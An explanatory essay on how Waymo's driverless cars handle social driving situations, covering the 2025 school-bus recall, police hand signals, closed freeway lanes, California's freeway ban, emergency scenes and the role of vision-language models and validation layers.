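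The result doesn't fully apply to streets, because a car that wrongly predicts a pedestrian will step aside may kill him, whereas a small robot at walking pace would only bruise his shin. Developers therefore have good reason to accept some freezing. But in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo argues that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

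Two robotaxis running the same software could in principle deadlock at a narrow gap, if each predicts that the other will go and so waits. A random delay or a fixed tie-break would usually solve this. A minor collision, rather than this kind of deadlock, probably caused the "standoff" in a video from San Francisco on 6 December 2025, which more than three million people have watched. It shows three Waymos blocking a dead-end street. Two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, had apparently stopped when it sensed them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). The woman who filmed the scene gave the same explanation in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*.

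### How selfish is the other driver?

Some drivers make room for a merging car and others close the gap. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), tried to estimate which kind of driver the car is facing. They used a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which expresses how much weight someone gives to another person's interests. In their model a driver maximises

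$$U=r_{\text{self}}\cos\varphi+r_{\text{other}}\sin\varphi$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the driver's own reward, $r_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's, and the angle $\varphi$ is the orientation. At 0° the driver cares only about herself, at 45° she weighs both equally, and at 90° she cares only about the other. A negative angle describes someone who will pay to make the other worse off.

Suppose that letting a car merge lowers a driver's reward by 2 units and raises the merging car's by 5. She will make room if $5\sin\varphi$ exceeds $2\cos\varphi$, which happens when $\varphi$ is above about 22°. A car that has tracked her for a few seconds can work backwards to the angle that best explains her driving. The method then treats the encounter as a game and computes an equilibrium, a set of paths in which neither driver could do better by changing only her own. Schwarting and colleagues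 tested it in simulated merges and left turns across traffic, and on recordings of real freeway driving. Estimating the angle cut the error in predicted paths by 25%.

Adding this single number brings a substantial gain, but the number can mislead. A driver who fails to make room may be selfish, or she may be looking at her phone. The car should respond differently in each case, because an inattentive driver may drift into it without having decided to compete with it. The method also relies on engineers' assumptions about what drivers find rewarding. These are reasonable for a freeway merge, where most people want to keep moving and avoid a crash, but it is much less clear what reward explains a man walking slowly down the middle of a street.

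Recent research has turned towards supplying that sort of knowledge. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the main bottleneck has shifted from perception to reasoning. They divide driving into three levels. The lowest covers sensing and basic control, the middle covers reactions to nearby road users, and the highest requires social common sense, knowledge of traffic law and an understanding of what others intend. At the highest level, for example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street slows down because a child may follow.

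Yu and colleagues admit that the boundaries are blurry. Merging into dense traffic can count as a reaction to the next car's speed or, when the negotiation is more complex, as social reasoning. They propose language-based models as the core of future systems and list implicit social negotiation among the unsolved problems. Their account of present systems fits driver assistance better than robotaxis, because it ties current abilities to Levels 2 and 3 and treats the social level as the barrier to Level 4. Thousands of Level 4 cars now negotiate merges every day. The open questions are how well they do it and what happens when a forecast about another road user interacts badly with a rule about how to treat them.

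### The school bus recall

American school buses carry flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so.

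Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is normally considerate, because a car that blocks a bus delays everyone aboard. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

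The expected-cost formula shows how a new predictor can have this effect even when the planner is unchanged. Let $q$ be the forecast probability that the bus driver wants to move and the car is blocking the bus. Suppose that blocking a bus costs 20 and driving past it costs 10. Waiting then has an expected cost of $20q$, so the car drives on whenever $q$ is above 0.5. If the old method typically gave 0.1 in this situation, the car would wait and the flaw in the costs would not show. If the new one sometimes gives 0.6, the car passes the bus. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may have used explicit rules instead of weights, but the recall report also describes an old feature and a new forecast that were harmful only in combination.

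In the failures that Waymo describes, the car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, but gave priority to the wrong social rule. A human driver would hardly see a conflict between the rules, because a bus that is letting children off isn't trying to leave, and a car waiting nearby is not in its way. The right answer doesn't take general intelligence, since it is in any driver's handbook. The fix was equally narrow, an update that stopped the software from ranking getting out of a vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. In terms of the formula, this amounts to removing every path past the bus from the list of candidates, so that no forecast, however wrong, can lead the car to choose one.

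### From Atlanta to the recall

The first known case of the fault dates from 22 September 2025, when a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then kept driving. On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street, with nobody inside supervising it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on this single media report, but it thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

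Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to recall the software and filed the report on 10 December. A software recall like this is a formal admission of a safety defect, but it doesn't require cars to return to a workshop. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

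The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more violations, 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Its lawyers listed them in a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). One car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets when children travel to and from school. Four days later, Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

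Austin ISD also complained that five of the violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. But the 19 videos end on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November. The cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet, so the cases are weak evidence against it, though they are good evidence that Waymo's assurance was premature.

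The videos also cast doubt on whether one fault explains every violation. Some cars stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, which fits Waymo's account. Others, NewsNation reported, drove past a first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed a second one. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A car that never begins to yield is hard to explain as a mistaken attempt to clear the way. The gap between the district's 19 violations and Waymo's 12 citations may also include cases with other causes.

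Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Cameras on all 519 of Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 violations a year, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall. Waymo accounted for a tiny share of Austin's violations, but it also has few of the city's cars. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

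### After the remedy

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. The company brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24. At least one of these was not caused by the original fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a stopped car past the bus.

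NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. It also mentions six violations recorded by public schools in Atlanta. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The blog adds that the total number of incidents is confidential.

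The later incidents show that the update did not end the violations. But most of the incidents could fall after the update even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, while the period since then is much longer and Waymo's fleet has grown. Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only where a camera or an officer catches it.

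To find out why, investigators need to know what the software calculated at each bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, told Waymo to supply video of each incident, the car's planned paths, its forecasts for the people and vehicles nearby, and an explanation of each decision. Such records can show whether a car missed the flashing lights, wrongly predicted what the bus would do, or followed bad advice. A rule that keeps the car still while a stop arm is out would help only in the second case, because the software must detect the arm to apply the rule.

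## Police directions and closed roads

A police officer directing traffic can give many different orders by hand, and some will contradict the traffic light. US states generally require drivers to follow the officer. Flaggers at road works have similar powers in many states, and a row of cones can close a lane even when nobody is there to direct traffic. A robotaxi therefore can't always rely on the traffic rules in its software or the lanes on its map, because people on the street can override them.

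### Reading a hand signal

Suppose a crowd is leaving a stadium and a police officer in a rain cape is directing traffic in place of the lights. She looks towards a robotaxi waiting at a red light and sweeps her arm towards a side street.

If a woman in a cape waves a robotaxi through a red light, its software has to decide whether she has the authority to do so before the car moves. A uniform, a reflective vest and a parked patrol car are good evidence, but the cape would hide a uniform. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. During a power cut, for example, a passer-by sometimes directs traffic quite competently, and human drivers tend to follow his signals while watching the cross traffic.

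A police officer may also be signalling to someone other than the robotaxi, such as the driver in the next lane or a pedestrian on the far kerb. People usually resolve this by eye contact, which isn't possible when the driver's seat is empty. The software has to infer whom the officer is signalling to from the angle of her face, shoulders and arm, and from whether the neighbouring cars have started to move.

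Hand signals can be ambiguous. A flapping hand can mean "hurry up" or "get back", and at night the only visible signal may be a moving torch. Developers have begun to use vision-language models to get hints about what such signals mean. A signal to go may apply to only the first few cars in a line, while a signal to stop usually applies until the officer lifts it.

Finally, a police direction suspends some rules and leaves the others in force. An officer may send a car through a red light, across a solid line, or the wrong way along a one-way street, but the car must still avoid hitting a pedestrian on the crossing. Hogan raises a problem specific to robotaxis: an officer's detour may lead onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to go. The officer is then overriding the company's operating domain as well as the traffic rules, and has no way of knowing it.

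A car can act sensibly without being certain about all this. Let $p$ be the probability that a signal is genuine and meant for the car. If obeying a false signal costs $F$ and ignoring a true one costs $I$, the car does better to obey when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+I}$$

Obeying a false signal to stop wastes perhaps ten seconds, so $F$ is 10, while ignoring a true one could cause a crash, so $I$ might be 1,000. The car should then stop if $p$ is above about 1%. Obeying a false signal to go through a red light is more dangerous than ignoring a true one. If $F$ is 1,000 and $I$ is 20, the car should go only if $p$ is above 98%. These numbers are invented, but with any reasonable ones the car should stop for almost anyone who holds up a hand, and run a red light only for someone who is almost certainly entitled to order it.

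### Forgetting an order

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, covering software older than a 17 September update. After stopping for an officer's hand signal, a car might move again and enter the junction without permission, according to a summary of the regulator's notice in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 界面.

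The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car stopped as ordered, lost sight of the officer and drove on. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), it described both this recall and the one for closed freeway lanes, filed the same day, as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

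The car had evidently recognised the signal, since it stopped. Remembering the signal is a separate ability, and the driving loop makes it easy to overlook. The system makes a new plan many times a second, which lets it correct bad forecasts. But if each plan uses only what the sensors detect at that moment, then once the officer is out of view, the system plans as if no order had been given, perhaps at a junction with a green light.

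The difference can be written down. Let $b_t$ be the probability, after $t$ seconds, that an order to stop still stands, and let $h$ be the chance that the officer lifts it in any one second. Then

$$b_{t+1}=\frac{(1-h)\,b_t\,L_{\text{stop}}}{(1-h)\,b_t\,L_{\text{stop}}+\bigl(1-(1-h)\,b_t\bigr)\,L_{\text{go}}}$$

where $L_{\text{stop}}$ is how probable the latest images are if the order stands, and $L_{\text{go}}$ is how probable they are if she has lifted it. Recognition supplies the two $L$ terms. Memory supplies $b_t$, the probability carried over from a second ago. When a passing truck hides the officer, the images are about equally probable either way, so the $L$ terms cancel and the formula shrinks to $b_{t+1}=(1-h)\,b_t$. The car's confidence should then fade slowly.

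Suppose the officer typically holds traffic for 30 seconds, so that $h$ is 1/30, and the car assigned a 98% probability to the order being in force when the truck arrived. After ten seconds without a view of her, that probability should still be 70%. With the 1% threshold from above, the car should stay put for more than two minutes. A car could fail here even if its gesture recogniser scored perfectly on a test of short video clips, because the clips never include a truck blocking the view of the officer.

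Waymo's software may have stored the order and then lost it. For example, a system might attach an order to the tracked person who gave it. If the tracker drops the officer when the truck passes and treats her as a new pedestrian when she reappears, the order is lost along with the old track. This mechanism is a guess, but it would produce the same behavior on the street.

A car that never dropped an officer's order to wait would sit through one green light after another if she drove away while out of its view. A sensible design would keep the order in force until someone lifts it or the officer has clearly gone, and call a remote human in the meantime. This doesn't require general intelligence, and a single stored variable would handle much of it. Deciding what counts as lifting the order is harder. An officer may turn her back to talk to a colleague, or hand over to another officer who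 doesn't repeat the signal. Human drivers work out from the rest of the scene whether they should still wait.

In the school bus violations, Waymo's cars also stopped or began to stop, then set off too early. But in the failures that Waymo described, the bus was in view the whole time and the software gave another rule priority over staying stopped, so a fix for one fault wouldn't fix the other.

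### Thirteen entries in the spring

Road closures have caused Waymo more trouble than hand signals, even though they last longer and usually come with signs and cones, which should make them easier to handle. Waymo described the first part of this history in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closed sign and into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April five more did the same. The road authorities had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before any car set out. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting about the cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

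On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

US federal guidance allows traffic cones on a straight stretch of road to stand as far apart, in feet, as twice the speed limit in miles per hour, so the gaps can be 130 feet long where the limit is 65 mph. A self-driving car that only avoided objects could drive between the cones. To stay out of the closed area, its software has to recognize that the cones form a line and treat that line as a boundary.

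Waymo attributed the entries to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The wording of the second cause resembles the school bus recall, where one rule also outranked another. A planner that picks the option with the lowest risk score will tend to favour a closed lane because it is empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the open lanes are merging and the car scores continuing among the other vehicles at 20 and braking hard in front of faster traffic at 18. The closed lane scores 1 for the risk of touching another vehicle, plus a penalty of 10 for crossing the line of cones. Its total of 11 is the lowest, so the car crosses the cones. If the penalty were 500, the car would brake instead. The error is that the car rates the closed lane safest because it is empty, when the authorities have cleared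 it for people working on foot.

A passenger's account fits this explanation. Elliot Slade told reporters that his Waymo "started freaking out" as it approached a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). He was about five minutes into a trip along Highway 101. The car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", with police following, he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Slade couldn't see what the software was calculating, but a car that picks the emptiest lane and then detects nothing ahead would behave much like this.

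### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board considered the issue on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars, all fifth-generation vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The company began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The update addressed both stated causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and ranking them above other freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if they recognize the zone late. Waymo improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and changed its operations so that staff could better identify planned closures and remote helpers could do more for a car that had entered one.

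The list is a thorough response to the spring failures, but Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers reports from the company's later recall documents. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the same documents, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

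Accounts differ on whether those last three entries happened before or after the update. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, puts three entries on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. If these are the same three, they happened the day before the update and can't show whether it worked. But according to both Rivers and Wilkins, the recall documents put the three entries after the update, and Rivers gives the date as 9 November. The timing of the next incident also supports the later date.

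The June remedy may have helped despite the later entries. The autumn recall covers sixth-generation cars as well as fifth-generation ones, and Waymo's fleet had grown over the summer, so the rate of entries per freeway mile may have fallen. Nobody outside the company can calculate that rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Why a fix for one set of closures fails to carry over to the next depends partly on how the software learns rare situations.

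Of the 24 entries from spring and autumn, 15 fell on just three dates. Human errors don't usually cluster like this, because when one driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car gets a layout wrong, the others probably will too. Imagine 100 closures that seven robotaxis each pass, with an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about seven closures get one stray car each. If the errors are completely shared, 99 closures get none and the other gets all seven, which is much harder on the road crew there. But if the operator reacts within minutes, it can spot the problem after the first car and keep the rest away.

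### The traffic break

The incident that attracted most attention involved a "traffic break" rather than cones. California's highway patrol sometimes uses this manoeuvre, which Hogan describes from experience, to clear debris from a freeway. One or more patrol cars join the road, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap in the traffic ahead. No sign announces the manoeuvre, and the patrol car's movement itself means roughly "stay behind me".

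Officers were holding back traffic in this way on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco, near John Daly Boulevard, when a driverless Waymo reached the front of the queue. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitated. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Several officers moved their cars to block it, one of them swerving into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. Potter and Hogan agree that the car was trying to get past, but Hogan's statement that it "tried to blow right by" is hard to reconcile with the hesitation in the video.

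The traffic break appears to have happened on 10 November, and the three construction-zone entries on 9 November. Maxwell (2026), writing on Wednesday 11 November in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dated the traffic break to the day before. On 17 November, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, placed it in the previous week. Rivers dates the entries to one day before the traffic break. Potter also puts the events one day apart but dates the traffic break to Friday 6 November, so both of Potter's dates are four days too early.

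Hogan uses the episode to argue that driving is a social activity and that this "was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis". He had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one, and it confused him. He still slowed down and stayed back, because an officer swerving across the road with flashing lights probably doesn't want to be passed. His general knowledge filled a gap in his training as a driver.

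It's weaker as evidence that a car needs such knowledge. A rule against overtaking police cars that are moving slowly with their lights on would have covered this case. An engineer could write that rule in an afternoon, though testing it would take far longer. But someone has to think of the rule first, and Hogan expects the industry to solve these situations one at a time, "recall by recall". Learning that way could be dangerous on a freeway. He doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but points out that a car that slips through reaches a stretch of road that the workers ahead believe is closed.

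### California's freeway ban

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, changed Waymo's permit to keep its cars off freeways. The order became public on 17 November. In a statement quoted by Rivers, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's cars kept driving into construction zones where crews and machinery were at work. He said the department judged this "an imminent hazard to public safety". The local news site SFist attributed the ban mainly to the traffic break. According to Potter, the department did cite that incident, but Groveman's statement was based on the construction zones, which could explain the ban even without the viral video.

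Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, including in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. In its replies, the company said that the entries on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and that it took public feedback seriously, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

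The absence of injuries counts in Waymo's favour, but 24 entries are too few to show how often one would kill a road worker. If one entry in 50 caused a death, there would still be a better than 60% chance of seeing no deaths in 24. The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because the entries came in clusters and recurred in two states over seven months, both before and after a recall meant to end them.

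On 19 November Waymo filed the second freeway recall, 26E086, which again covers 4,488 cars. Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. At the end of the month the company was still working on a software remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways altogether. It has shrunk the operating domain because the driving system couldn't reliably detect when part of that domain had closed. This avoids the problem but makes trips longer. Before the cars can return to freeways, the DMV requires Waymo to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department has given no date for its decision.

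These findings concern only Waymo, which has had more chances to fail than its US rivals because it has driven more miles. The recalls don't show whether a Tesla or a Zoox would have interpreted the cones correctly.

### Police and fire scenes

Most emergency scenes combine the problems of hand signals and road closures. A car may encounter an officer, tape, a fire engine parked across two lanes and people running, in an arrangement that lasts an hour or so and is not repeated exactly.

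The best-known cases from another company involve Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business. In January 2023, one of its driverless cars entered the scene of a fire in San Francisco and approached the hoses. Firefighters could not stop it until they smashed a front window, the city's transport agencies told the state regulator that month. That March, after a storm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and into fallen overhead wires. Tape is an extreme version of the cone problem because a car can drive through it without being damaged, so a system that ranks objects by the damage they could do will rank it last.

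In August 2023 a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was answering a call. The passenger went to hospital, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. The car had obeyed the signal, but a siren suspends the right of way that a green light normally gives. The car had to recognize this before the fire engine came into clear view from behind the buildings.

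In late 2025, a bystander in downtown Los Angeles filmed a Waymo car with passengers inside turning through a police stop while a suspect lay on the ground nearby. Waymo told reporters that the car was in the area for about 15 seconds. A human driver would have known from the drawn guns and the shouting to stay away, even if the lane was open and the light was green. A rule about cones, sirens or hand signals would help less here than in any other example in this section.

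### Arrangements with emergency services

Officers can't rely on a robotaxi to interpret every scene, so regulators have tried to give them other ways to control it. California requires each company to give police and fire services a plan that explains how to reach its remote staff, tell whether the car is driving itself, turn off self-driving mode and move the car safely. Companies also train police and fire crews in person.

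AB 1777, a 2024 state law, added duties from 1 July 2026. Every driverless car must have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside it can talk to a remote human, and the company must keep a telephone line open for emergency services. Officials can send the company an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Because there is no driver to ticket, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company if its car breaks a traffic law.

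The boundary is the most promising of these tools, because it replaces a scene the car would have to interpret with a line on a map, which the car handles well. It suits a house fire that will last all evening, but not a traffic break, where the patrol cars are moving and the operation may be over in a few minutes. The highway patrol told NBC Bay Area that officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident on Interstate 280. When the car tried to get past them, they blocked it as they would have blocked a human driver.

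## Vision-language models in the driving system

Developers want driving systems to use general knowledge in unfamiliar scenes, as a human driver can at his first traffic break, instead of needing a separate rule for each scene. Their main tool for this is the vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text that can describe and reason about a scene. Its training data cover far more than traffic, so they probably include fires, funerals and roadblocks. Some developers use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which also outputs a path for the car to drive.

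### Fast and slow processing

Waymo builds its software around a large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Two parts of the model process the street scene in parallel, and Waymo compares them to fast and slow thinking.

The fast part is the sensor fusion encoder. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with embeddings, long strings of numbers that can carry details the list omits. The slow part, the Driving VLM, works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then fine-tuned it on Waymo's own driving data. Both parts feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and proposes paths for the car.

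Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire. Suppose it is in the right-hand lane and the left-hand lane is empty. The sensor fusion encoder detects a stationary vehicle with free space beside it, which looks like an ordinary case for overtaking. As with the funeral procession, the objects' positions and speeds don't contain the information that matters, so a car that relied on the encoder alone might drive past within a few feet of the flames. The VLM can recognise the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round.

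The VLM provides "hints" but doesn't steer the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Waymo also mentions using them to interpret an officer's hand signals at a collision, though the November recall shows that a car can recognise a signal and still fail to keep obeying it.

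This arrangement suits scenes that last long enough for the car to use the hint. If a hint takes two seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 27 metres before it arrives. That is acceptable if the fire is 150 metres ahead. The hint would come too late for a child who runs out between parked cars, but there the car needs quick braking more than general knowledge.

### From large models to the car's computer

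The full-sized models are too big to run in a car in real time. Waymo therefore uses them as teachers for smaller student models, a process called distillation. (It adapts the same foundation model for its simulator and for the critic that grades the driving.)

In the standard form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every option, and not just what one driver did in one recording. If $p_T(\tau)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to path $\tau$, and $p_S(\tau)$ is the student's, training reduces

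$$D=\sum_\tau p_T(\tau)\log\frac{p_T(\tau)}{p_S(\tau)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the teacher, given the burning vehicle, assigns 70% to turning round, 25% to waiting and 5% to driving past. A recording might contain only a driver who waited. The student gets all three numbers, including the low one for driving past.

A small network can't store everything a large one does, however, and the student trains only on the scenes its engineers supply. If none of those scenes includes a hearse, the student may never learn what the teacher learned about funerals. Waymo says distillation preserves the superior performance of the large models, but gives no figures for how much of their general knowledge the smaller ones retain.

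### What the validation layer can catch

The path that the onboard model proposes still has to pass the validation layer, a separate system that also uses AI. Waymo says this layer checks every path against physical constraints and traffic laws. If a path would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

How much protection this adds depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Let $r$ be the rate at which the driving model proposes dangerous paths and $m$ the share of those that the checker misses. Dangerous paths then get through at the rate

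$$d=rm$$

If the model proposes one dangerous path in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses one in 100 of those, one decision in 100,000 goes wrong. But suppose half of the dangerous paths arise because the sensors or the shared software missed something, so the checker lacks the same information. The checker will miss all of that half, which raises its miss rate $m$ to about 0.5, and about one decision in 2,000 will go wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that a checker is of limited use unless it has evidence independent of the model's.

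Waymo published its description of the backstop in August 2026. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times in October and November, so the backstop evidently let those paths through. Perhaps the software had not recognised the line of cones as a boundary, so the backstop had no closure to check the paths against.

Driving past the burning vehicle may be lawful and free of collisions, so a check of physics and traffic law could well approve the path. Waymo says that the layer also draws on reasoning inspired by generative AI, which might catch some such cases. The opposite error, stopping for no reason, is harder to catch because the stop breaks no physical limit. This could happen if the VLM mistakes low sun on a windscreen for flames.

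### The dispute over end-to-end systems

The argument for the end-to-end systems that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building is that conventional systems discard useful detail. When one part of the software summarises the street for the next, it may reduce a pedestrian to a box with a position and a speed, leaving out her glance over her shoulder. A single network can keep any detail that helps it choose a better path.

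*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that end-to-end training removes the hand-built interfaces between parts, so engineers can improve the whole system together by adding data. The paper concedes that existing end-to-end systems are still fragile in rare and dangerous situations. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo also say that such systems are easier to scale and need fewer human labels.

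Waymo objects that a pure end-to-end system is a black box, so engineers struggle to find out how it reached a mistaken decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried such systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He added that even the largest AI models still "hallucinate", or output things with no basis in their input, and that nobody can click "refresh" on a car. Axios reports no figures from Waymo's trials, so outsiders have to take his conclusion about them on trust.

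The two designs are more similar than claimed. Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, so training can use an error in the final path to correct the earliest stages, and the model's embeddings carry details that engineers did not specify in advance. Waymo's design differs in keeping an explicit list of objects and road features that other software can check. A rival could add a checker to the output of an end-to-end network, but the checker would need its own information about where the objects are, so the rival would be rebuilding part of what the end-to-end design had removed.

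Each side's position also suits its business. As Axios notes, the standards that Waymo wants regulators to adopt would reward its long head start in testing and driving data. Newer companies gain if regulators and investors believe that better AI lets them skip much of that work. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars also use lidar and detailed maps. Each company defends the equipment it has. NVIDIA sells the processors that large driving models run on.

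Waymo also uses the term "false summit" for the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it is driverless. Waymo names no company, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads this as aimed at Tesla. Tesla now has driverless cars on the road in Texas, so the approach can evidently produce some driverless service. Waymo's warning about safety can be tested only against that service's crash record.

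### Tests on recorded streets

Researchers have tested whether language-based models drive better in rare situations, but the tests differ in how much the car's choices affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recording and proposes a path, and a formula scores the path without anything in the recording changing. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its path and must keep driving from where it ends up. Waymo considers replay alone insufficient because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

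Waymo's public benchmark for rare situations is open-loop. Xu and colleagues built it from 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which include construction zones, animals on the road and workers directing traffic. To check how rare these situations were, they used 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. At that rate, about 10,000 of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 would have qualified.

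Older benchmarks usually measured the distance between the software's path and the one the driver actually took. This penalises a car for swerving left around a fallen scooter when the driver swerved right, even if both were safe. Xu and colleagues instead had trained raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A proposed path gets the full score $s$ of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond that its score is

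$$s\times 0.1^{\,e-1}$$

where $e$ is the larger of its sideways and lengthwise errors, each divided by the permitted error. At twice the permitted distance, the score falls to a tenth. The software keeps its best match among the three paths, and no path ends up with less than 4.

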